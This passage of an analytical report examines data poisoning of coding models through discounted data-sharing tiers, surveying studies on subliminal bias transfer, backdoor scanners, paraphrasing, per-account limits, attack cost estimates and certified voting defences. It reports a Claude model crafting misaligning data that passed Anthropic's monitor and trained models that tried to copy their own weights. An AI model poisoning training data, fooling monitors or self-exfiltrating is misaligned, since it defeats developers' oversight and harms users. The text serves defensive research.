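The judge was GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told it the target, how they had made the data and which model had written it, and showed it examples of the bias. It flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, depending on the target. A less informed judge, which had to work out for itself what was suspicious, flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned answers but 7.8% of a clean dataset. Deleting what either judge flagged left the attack largely intact.

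Outlier filters did no better. GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time after spectral signatures, activation clustering or two related methods had cleaned the data. The researchers also trained a classifier on poisoned answers for the same four targets, data that no real provider would have. It stopped the pro-Stalin attack but not the other three.

These defences can work very well when each example contains something to recognise. When poisoned examples contained a strange inserted word, both the less informed judge and a filter based on word frequencies caught all of them. The fully informed judge also caught every example in a set of facts about Hitler's life that can make a model adopt his persona. In another test, the researchers hid a code in the answers to 1,035 harmless quiz questions and mixed them with 1,035 ordinary ones. Given the key to the code,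 a judge based on GPT-5 removed all of the coded answers and none of the others.

With Phantom Transfer, nobody knows what that something would be. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov and colleagues admit that they can't identify the poison even though they made it. Models may learn from ordinary text which turns of phrase go with which opinions, so that the teacher's wording carries its bias to any student trained on similar text. This would explain why open-ended requests, such as telling a story, carried the bias far better than requests with only a few sensible answers.

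A discounted tier is safer from this attack than the judge's failure suggests, because the effect depended on the share of poisoned data. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 and 6,000. Both training sets were 40% poisoned, and most of the others were entirely poisoned. No contributor could supply that large a share of a big provider's data, although it might be possible in a very narrow field.

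Draganov and colleagues used only short answers and didn't test coding ability or reinforcement learning. Their attack also conveyed sentiment, not insecure code. A particular security flaw has to appear as specific code, unlike a liking for the United Kingdom, which can show up in many small word choices. A preference for one library lies somewhere in between, and I'd want to see it tested before assuming it would pass through filtered data in the same way.

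### A judge the attacker can practise on

In the Anthropic study *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that could keep trying. They asked a Claude model to produce training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

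Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that it succeeded in every run and produced nine such datasets. The researchers got similar results when they trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B on the data. Some of these models tried to expand their own capabilities, and in a few tests they tried to copy their own weights.

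The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided, and the screen is only one of the company's defences. Claude wrote the whole fine-tuning dataset, while a contributor's sessions would be mixed with everyone else's. A contributor also can't submit a session to the provider's filter and see whether it passes. The nearest substitute is the probing that Sun, Du and colleagues described, in which the attacker waits for the next model and checks what it has learned, which is far slower than practising on the filter.

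A provider can preserve this advantage by keeping the details of its filters secret. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author describes as rough, suggests restricting this information inside the company as well, because an employee could be the attacker. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the filters work.

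### Paraphrasing

A provider can also have another model rewrite every example, without trying to detect the poison, in the hope of removing whatever the attacker hid in the wording. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer in the poisoned datasets. The table shows the share of questions on which the student then named the target, alongside the results for the fully informed judge and for deleting 10% of the answers at random.

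| Student | Target | Random deletion | Fully informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
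| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both defences as marginal. That is fair for the judge, which lowered the average of the eight results from 58% to 51%, but paraphrasing lowered it to 36% and cut the pro-Reagan effect on GPT-4.1 Mini by more than two-thirds. Paraphrasing still failed as a defence, because the average remained well above the clean models' near-zero figures and the pro-UK result for GPT-4.1 Mini rose. A provider that combined it with other measures would get some benefit.

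Both defences also failed against a backdoor version of the attack. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the student favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned a particular politician. The attack worked much less well when the researchers tried the reverse, making the student favour the politician when the prompt mentioned Catholicism.

Paraphrasing is harder with code than with conversation. Changing a single character can break a program, so the provider would have to rerun the tests after each rewrite. In an agent's session, the commands and their results also have to match, and a rewritten edit may no longer produce the error message that follows it. A rewriting model good enough to repair the flaws it finds might remove some insecure code as a side effect, but the next model would then learn the rewriting model's habits instead of what made the original sessions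 worth paying for. Paraphrasing also wouldn't help against an attacker who promotes a library, because a faithful rewrite would keep the library.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Suppose a provider discovers that its new model recommends an obscure date library, and wants to know which sessions caused this. Data attribution is the study of such questions. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* treats most poisoning experiments as controlled studies of data attribution, because the researchers know exactly what they changed in the data and measure what changed in the model.

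The most direct method is to remove a session, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Besides being expensive, this can fail when an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples. If 250 are enough and the attacker got 1,000 into the data, removing any one of them changes nothing. Removing a tenth of all contributors might still leave about 900, so the provider could test each tenth in turn and wrongly conclude that none was responsible.

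It would be easier to search the training data for the library's name and look up which accounts submitted those sessions, provided the company had kept the data and recorded where each example came from. Forethought recommends in a note that companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, which they could also use when auditing the finished model. The note is about much graver attacks than a biased choice of library, such as making future AI systems secretly loyal to one person, but the same record would help with both.

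Searching for a name works only if the provider has noticed the behaviour and the behaviour is visible in the poisoned data. A backdoor planted with data like that in Phantom Transfer meets neither condition. No known published study has tried to trace a behaviour back to individual contributors on a data-sharing tier.

### Training with and without contributors' data

A provider can also train two models in the same way, one with contributors' sessions and one without, and compare their behaviour. Suppose each model completes 1,000 tasks that involve dates, and the model trained without the sessions picks a certain library 20% of the time while the other picks it 26% of the time. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which answers were sampled.

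The gap wouldn't prove an attack, because honest contributors may like the library. Two training runs can also differ by chance, as Pallakonda and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed. The provider would therefore need several runs of each kind, which is affordable for a short round of fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. Smaller models are cheaper to compare but may be a poor guide to larger ones, which were more vulnerable in some of the poisoning experiments.

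A provider that is worried about one batch of data should train one model on the full training mixture and another on everything except that batch, then compare the two. Training a small model on the suspicious batch alone could miss the poison. Clarke and colleagues showed that poison can have no effect by itself and still create a backdoor when the training mixture also contains similar clean data.

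Comparing answers can easily miss a backdoor, so the provider can also compare weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests a method that uses the difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and its base model to rank 72,558 tokens as possible triggers. The method ranked the real trigger at the top in three of five backdoored models. In the other two, the top tokens came from the backdoor's output, which would also be a useful clue.

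The researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but without the backdoor. In the same three cases, the trigger ranked high for the control too. So the method found a word that training had made the model sensitive to, but such a word doesn't necessarily set off bad behaviour. Data from honest contributors would make a new model sensitive to thousands of other words, such as the names of new libraries, and someone would have to check them.

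### Scanners for backdoored models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) addresses the easier question of whether a model has any backdoor at all. Its scanner also examines the change in weights, and flags a model that scores higher than every model in a clean set. It detected every backdoored model in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the change in weights, the scanner flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the two initial false alarms show that a harmless change in training settings can look like an attack.

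Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without a clean model for comparison. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model little more than the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, and the model often responds with fragments of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring pieces of text and tests them as possible triggers.

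Two signs suggest that a piece of text is a trigger. The model's attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token, shows that the model processes the text almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random, because the trigger leads to one fixed response. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so a scanner doesn't have to find the exact text.

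*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the same tests, it also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's weights, so providers can use it but customers can't check a commercial model themselves.

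Backdoors that respond to a topic may be much harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fantasy series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with the series. The researchers tested only the idea that a poisoned model's unprompted output will expose its backdoor, not Microsoft's complete scanner. Still, an attacker targeting one kind of software, such as payment systems, would be using a topic as the trigger.

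Someone without access to a model's weights can do less to detect a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed models their own output and watched for the trigger to appear. The trigger appeared in about 2.2% of rounds, and clean models produced false alarms in 0.17%. If the rounds were independent, 100 of them would find a backdoor about 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time. But the results varied too much between models for these averages to be reliable. With Qwen-3, the method found the trigger in 7% of rounds. With Llama-3.2, it found the trigger once in 190 rounds, while the clean version produced two false alarms in 193.

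A provider can also watch for backdoors after release. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether the meaning of a model's answers drifts from normal. It was 92.5% accurate, and its only errors were backdoored answers that it missed. The test used one backdoored model, and the monitor has not yet been tested on backdoors that insert vulnerabilities into code.

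Questioning the model directly has had mixed success. Draganov and colleagues asked a model poisoned with Phantom Transfer about its preferences and had GPT-5 judge whether its answers were suspicious. GPT-5 flagged all of them, but it also flagged 30% of a clean model's answers. Questioning worked much less well on the backdoored version. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over many turns, could hardly distinguish either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

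### Removing the poison by further training

A provider that suspects poison but can't find it can train the model further on clean data. In earlier experiments, this often weakened backdoors, especially when the researchers knew what the backdoor did, but some backdoors survived. Another approach, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this approach improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

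A little fine-tuning on good data can largely undo broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on one narrow kind of bad data, such as incorrect health advice. Fine-tuning one of these models on correct health data for only 35 steps reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%. In training sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared only when the share of bad data reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%, far more than an attacker could expect to supply on a big tier. At 5% bad data, an internal feature linked to the misalignment was already active, although the model still passed every behavioural test. A provider that monitored such features might therefore get an early warning, if it knew which ones to watch.

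A low misalignment score after clean training can be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Only 0.1% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers added standing instructions that resembled those in the insecure-code data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were misaligned. A provider of coding models should therefore repeat its safety tests inside the coding agent, with the instructions and tools that customers use.

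## Estimating the cost of an attack and the effect of limits per account

Providers don't publish most of the numbers that determine how much it would cost to poison a model through a discounted tier. A calculation with assumed numbers can still show which defences would raise the cost most.

Suppose an attacker submits *N* poisoned sessions. The provider selects a share *i* of them for training (the inclusion rate), and its filters catch a share *f* of those it selected. The expected number of poisoned sessions in the training data is

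*N* × *i* × (1 − *f*)

The example below also needs a target number, a session length and a price. Only the price is public.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sessions needed in training | 250 | Assumption, borrowed from Souly and colleagues |
| Inclusion rate | 1% | Assumption |
| Share caught by filters | 90% | Assumption |
| Length of a session | 20,000 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens | Assumption |
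| Price per million tokens | $0.10 for input, $0.20 for output | Meta's Contributor prices |

With these values, one poisoned session in a thousand reaches the training data, so the attacker has to submit 250,000 sessions. At 0.24 cents each, they cost $600 in total. If each session were a single request, one team could send them all in about 42 hours at 100 requests a minute. Meta has set no end date for the discount, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*.

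The cost changes a great deal with the two rates that outsiders know least about:

| Inclusion rate | No filter | 90% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 | $60 | $600 |
| 1% | $60 | $600 | $6,000 |
| 0.1% | $600 | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Cutting the inclusion rate to a tenth of its value raises the attacker's cost as much as improving the filter so that it catches 99% of poisoned sessions instead of 90%. But it throws away nine-tenths of the honest sessions the provider would have used, whereas a better filter discards only the honest sessions it wrongly flags. The attacker's inclusion rate may also be higher than the average. If the provider prefers sessions in which the tests pass, for example, the attacker can submit sessions in which they do.

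Real agent sessions are usually much longer than the ones in this example. The earlier session with a million input tokens, mostly cached, cost about 3 cents on the Contributor tier, so 250,000 of them would cost around $8,000. Meta's rate limit would then matter more than the price. If each session made 200 requests, the limit would allow each team 720 sessions a day. One team would need almost a year to run all 250,000, but 100 teams would need less than four days.

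### Why the price is a weak barrier

At Meta's standard prices, the 250,000 short sessions would cost about $8,400, 14 times as much as at the discounted prices. But Meta doesn't train on standard-tier data, so this ratio doesn't show how much cheaper the discount makes the attack.

A fairer comparison is with free services that train on users' data by default, such as GitHub's free Copilot plan. Meta's consumer agent, Muse, also lets the company use people's queries unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). On the Contributor tier itself, the $5 of credit Vercel gives non-paying users each month would cover about 2,080 of the short sessions, so about 120 such accounts could submit all 250,000 in a month. Ending the discount would therefore do little to stop an attacker who could use a free tier instead.

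Raising the price might even backfire, since doubling it would cost the attacker only another $600 but could drive away honest users.

### How far the estimate could be off

The formula gives an average. If the provider decided on each session independently, the number included in the data would typically vary by about 16 either side of 250. An attacker who submitted 14% more sessions would have about a 98% chance of getting at least 250 included.

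A filter's decisions about different sessions may not be independent. A filter that catches 90% of poison might miss one session in ten from every attack, or it might remove nine attacks in ten completely and miss the tenth. The expected number of poisoned sessions that get through is the same, but in the second case extra sessions of the same kind wouldn't help the attacker. A provider should therefore test its filters on many different attacks and report how often each gets through, as well as the average share of poison caught.

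The figure of 250 sessions is even less certain. It comes from pretraining experiments with a simple backdoor and could be far too low for a subtle change to a leading coding model. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents in their main attack. With the other assumptions unchanged, getting that many sessions into training would take 500 million submissions and cost $1.2 million. The submissions would total 11 trillion tokens, roughly the minimum amount of text Meta reports using to train Muse Spark. A provider would probably notice that much traffic.

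The number needed could also be lower than 250. Sun and colleagues had some success with only nine poisoned corrections, although in a tiny model, and getting nine sessions into training would cost $22. A serious attacker might well want the model to add a hidden security flaw suited to whatever code it is editing, but no known experiment provides a usable number for that kind of attack.

The price would deter an attacker only if the attack needed an enormous number of sessions. For attacks that need hundreds or thousands, the provider has to rely on selection, filtering and limits on how much each person can contribute.

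### Limits per account

If the provider trains on at most *m* sessions from each account, an attacker needs at least 250/*m* accounts to get 250 poisoned sessions into the data. That is 25 accounts if *m* is 10 and 250 if *m* is 1. Anthropic's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that a well-organised attacker could manage either number.

The limit is more effective if the provider applies it before filtering. If the provider selects ten sessions from each account and the filter then removes 90% of the poison, each of the attacker's accounts contributes one poisoned session on average, and the attacker needs about 250 accounts instead of 25. If the provider applied the limit after filtering, it could replace each rejected session with another from the same account, giving the attacker more chances to get poison past the filter.

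A limit of this kind has little effect on honest users when the inclusion rate is low. A developer who runs 20 sessions a day submits about 600 a month. At a rate of 1%, the provider would select around six of them, so a limit of ten a month would seldom affect this developer. But an attacker who sent 250,000 sessions from one account in a month would have about 2,500 selected, and the limit would remove all but ten. The provider should also limit the total from each account that goes into any one model, since ten a month still adds up to 120 a year.

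The provider must decide what counts as an account. A limit for each API key would be useless, because customers can create more keys. A limit for each team would treat a company with a thousand developers like a student working alone, and discard most of the company's data. A reseller's account may also carry traffic from thousands of people. The safety identifier that LLM Gateway forwards to Meta might help, but a limit based on it would be only as reliable as the reseller's checks.

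### Making accounts harder to get or use

If a new account costs the attacker *a* dollars, the limit adds 250*a*/*m* dollars to the cost of the attack. With *m* = 1, $10 accounts would add $2,500, and $200 accounts would add $50,000. These account prices are invented, but they show why a limit needs identity checks.

Identity checks also put off honest people. Most professionals can easily provide a bank card, but requiring one may exclude students, who are among the most likely to want the discount. Requiring a passport would exclude more attackers, but also people who are willing to share their hobby code with Meta but not their documents. If a check halved the honest opt-in rate, the attackers' share of contributors would rise unless the check also kept out at least half of them, and it would roughly double if the check kept out none. But if an attack depends on the number of poisoned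 sessions rather than their share, keeping out any attacker helps.

A provider could avoid some of this burden by giving unverified newcomers the discount but leaving their sessions out of training. The provider would then be paying for data it didn't use. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many newcomers later verify their accounts.

Random sampling makes it harder for an attacker to tailor sessions to the selection rule. It works best if the provider picks accounts at random and then takes one session from each, because an attacker then gains nothing by sending more sessions from the same account. If the provider picked 1% of accounts, an attacker would need 25,000 accounts to get 250 sessions selected, or 250,000 accounts to get 250 sessions past a filter that caught 90% of those selected. Newcomers would have the same chance of being picked as anyone else. But a tier with a million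 contributors would yield only 10,000 sessions, and many of them might be uninteresting.

The provider can also wait before it trains on a session. A delay of three months gives it time to notice that a group of accounts shares a payment method, and to delete their sessions before training on them. The delay hardly affects new users, but the provider has to store everyone's code for longer, and Cursor couldn't run its five-hour training cycle this way. Waiting doesn't help if the provider finds nothing suspicious in that time.

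Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that timing also matters because an attacker normally can't backdate poisoned examples, as the company records when each one arrives. But an attacker can pose as many different users and submit more poison than a defence allows for. Wang and Feizi therefore describe an attack by how long before the end of data collection it began and how long it lasted, with no limit on the number of poisoned examples.

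The provider could apply the same idea to account history by giving sessions from new accounts little weight in training and more as the accounts age. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when the learning rate was lower. A lower weight might have a similar effect, although no known study has tested this. A patient attacker could get around the low weight by opening accounts early and using them normally for a year. At ten short sessions a day, that would cost about $9 per account, or around $2,200 for 250 accounts. Honest newcomers can't plan ahead this way, so the next model would learn less from students and people working with new tools.

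None of these measures stops text planted in a popular code repository. Suppose 50,000 honest contributors use a library, and each has five sessions in which the agent reads the library's documentation. At the same inclusion and filtering rates as before, 250 of those 250,000 sessions would reach the training data. Many of the accounts would have long, normal histories, and few would have even one session selected, so neither weighting by history nor a limit of ten per account would help.

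A provider could instead limit how many selected sessions contain the same passage. But genuine documentation also appears in many sessions, and the provider wants the model to learn it. The limit would have to be loose enough to allow this documentation, or apply only to text with unusual content, such as instructions addressed to an agent.

### Defences with a proof

A certified defence proves that, for a particular input, no set of up to *k* poisoned examples could have changed the model's answer, whatever they contained.

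*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by voting. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of many groups, called partitions, and the developer trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on the answer. Adding a poisoned example changes only one partition, so it can change only one vote. The proof pessimistically assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on its partition.

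Each model the attacker controls can take a vote from the winning answer and give it to the runner-up. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the attacker therefore has to control at least

(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2

models to change the result. For example, if 400 of 500 models choose one date library and 100 choose another, it would take at least 150 poisoned examples to reverse the choice.

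The guarantee can't exceed half the number of partitions, but adding partitions leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 1,200 models, about 50 images each. Together the models recognised 95.9% of digits, and for at least half of the test images the guarantee covered up to 448 added or removed training images. Small colour photographs were much harder to classify. With 50 models, accuracy was 70.2% and the median guarantee covered nine images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median guarantee to five images, because the weaker models agreed less often.

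The results were much better when the attacker could change only the labels, because each model could learn from all of the photographs and only the labels had to be partitioned. With 1,000 partitions, the guarantee covered 392 false labels at 89.0% accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees with fewer partitions by taking into account how each model learns, instead of assuming the worst case. These better figures don't carry over to a data-sharing tier because, although false ratings resemble false labels, a contributor also chooses the task.

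A provider could also assign all of an account's sessions to a single partition. Levine and Feizi don't propose this, but their proof would still apply. An attacker with 20 accounts could then change at most 20 votes, however many sessions each account submitted. An attacker with 24,000 accounts would probably reach all 500 partitions, and the guarantee would then give no protection. Text planted in a popular library would also reach all the partitions, through honest accounts.

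The proof also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The provider doesn't need to know the trigger, because the models vote on a prompt containing it as they would on any other.

### Voting with language models

Voting is harder with language models because they write one token at a time, and changing one token can alter everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish stability, which guarantees that the attacker can't change any token, from validity, which guarantees that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output but allows harmless changes of wording. A coding provider would care mostly about validity, since it doesn't matter if a poisoned model names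 a variable differently.

They tested validity on an agent that had to choose the right tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool, which is close to the maximum guarantee possible with 500 partitions.

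Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require just as much computation. All the copies also started from the same pretrained model, so the proof covers only the fine-tuning data. Poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

The guarantees were weaker for longer answers. In a test with preference data and 20 partitions, the guarantee against nine poisoned examples lasted only eight or nine tokens of a harmful answer on average. It lasted at least 21 tokens when Ghitu and Wicker required the attacker to succeed on many prompts at once. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one session, and the attacker needs only one harmful command.

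Voting worked better against an actual attack than the proof guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to insert a target such as Tesla into the answers. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but at most 5.7% of the time on 20 models voting together. Splitting the data leaves each model with the same share of poisoned examples but only a twentieth of the number, which may explain the improvement if the number matters more than the share. Ghitu and Wicker still consider triggered backdoors an open problem for language models.

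Partitioning by time would require less training to keep up to date. Wang and Feizi propose training one new model in each period and letting the most recent ones vote. If a provider trained a model on each month's sessions and the latest 24 voted, an attacker who started three months ago could have influenced at most three of them, even with unlimited accounts. Wang and Feizi built their benchmark from news headlines, which the models had to sort into 41 categories, a far simpler task than writing code.

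### Attackers who adapt

These proofs treat the training data as a fixed collection. If a provider updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, an attacker can see what worked and adjust. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this. In its setup, the model learns from one example at a time, and each example has a fixed probability *ε* of coming from an attacker who knows everything the model has learned so far. The paper proves an upper limit on the long-run average damage, whatever strategy the attacker uses.

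The simplest case they study is estimating an average. Suppose a provider keeps a running average of ratings between 0 and 1. If honest ratings average *μ* and the attacker always submits *z*, the running average settles around

(1 − *ε*)*μ* + *εz*

If honest ratings average 0.8, an attacker who supplies 2% of the ratings and always gives 0 would lower the average to about 0.78. The damage is limited because the attacker can't submit a rating outside the scale, such as −1,000. An adaptive attacker can also time false ratings to exaggerate random swings in the average, and the proof also covers this case.

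Bose and colleagues use their limits to choose training settings that balance accuracy against possible damage. They did this for averages and for linear classifiers, which make decisions by adding up weighted features. In tests on image classifiers, they considered attackers who supplied 1% to 5% of the data, and no attack they tried did more damage than the proof allowed. They also applied the method to ratings of language-model answers, but trained only a linear model on features from BERT, an older language model. They leave deep learning to future work, so no comparable guarantee yet exists for training a whole coding model on live feedback. The proof also assumes *ε* is known, but a provider that can't tell how many accounts belong to one attacker doesn't know it.
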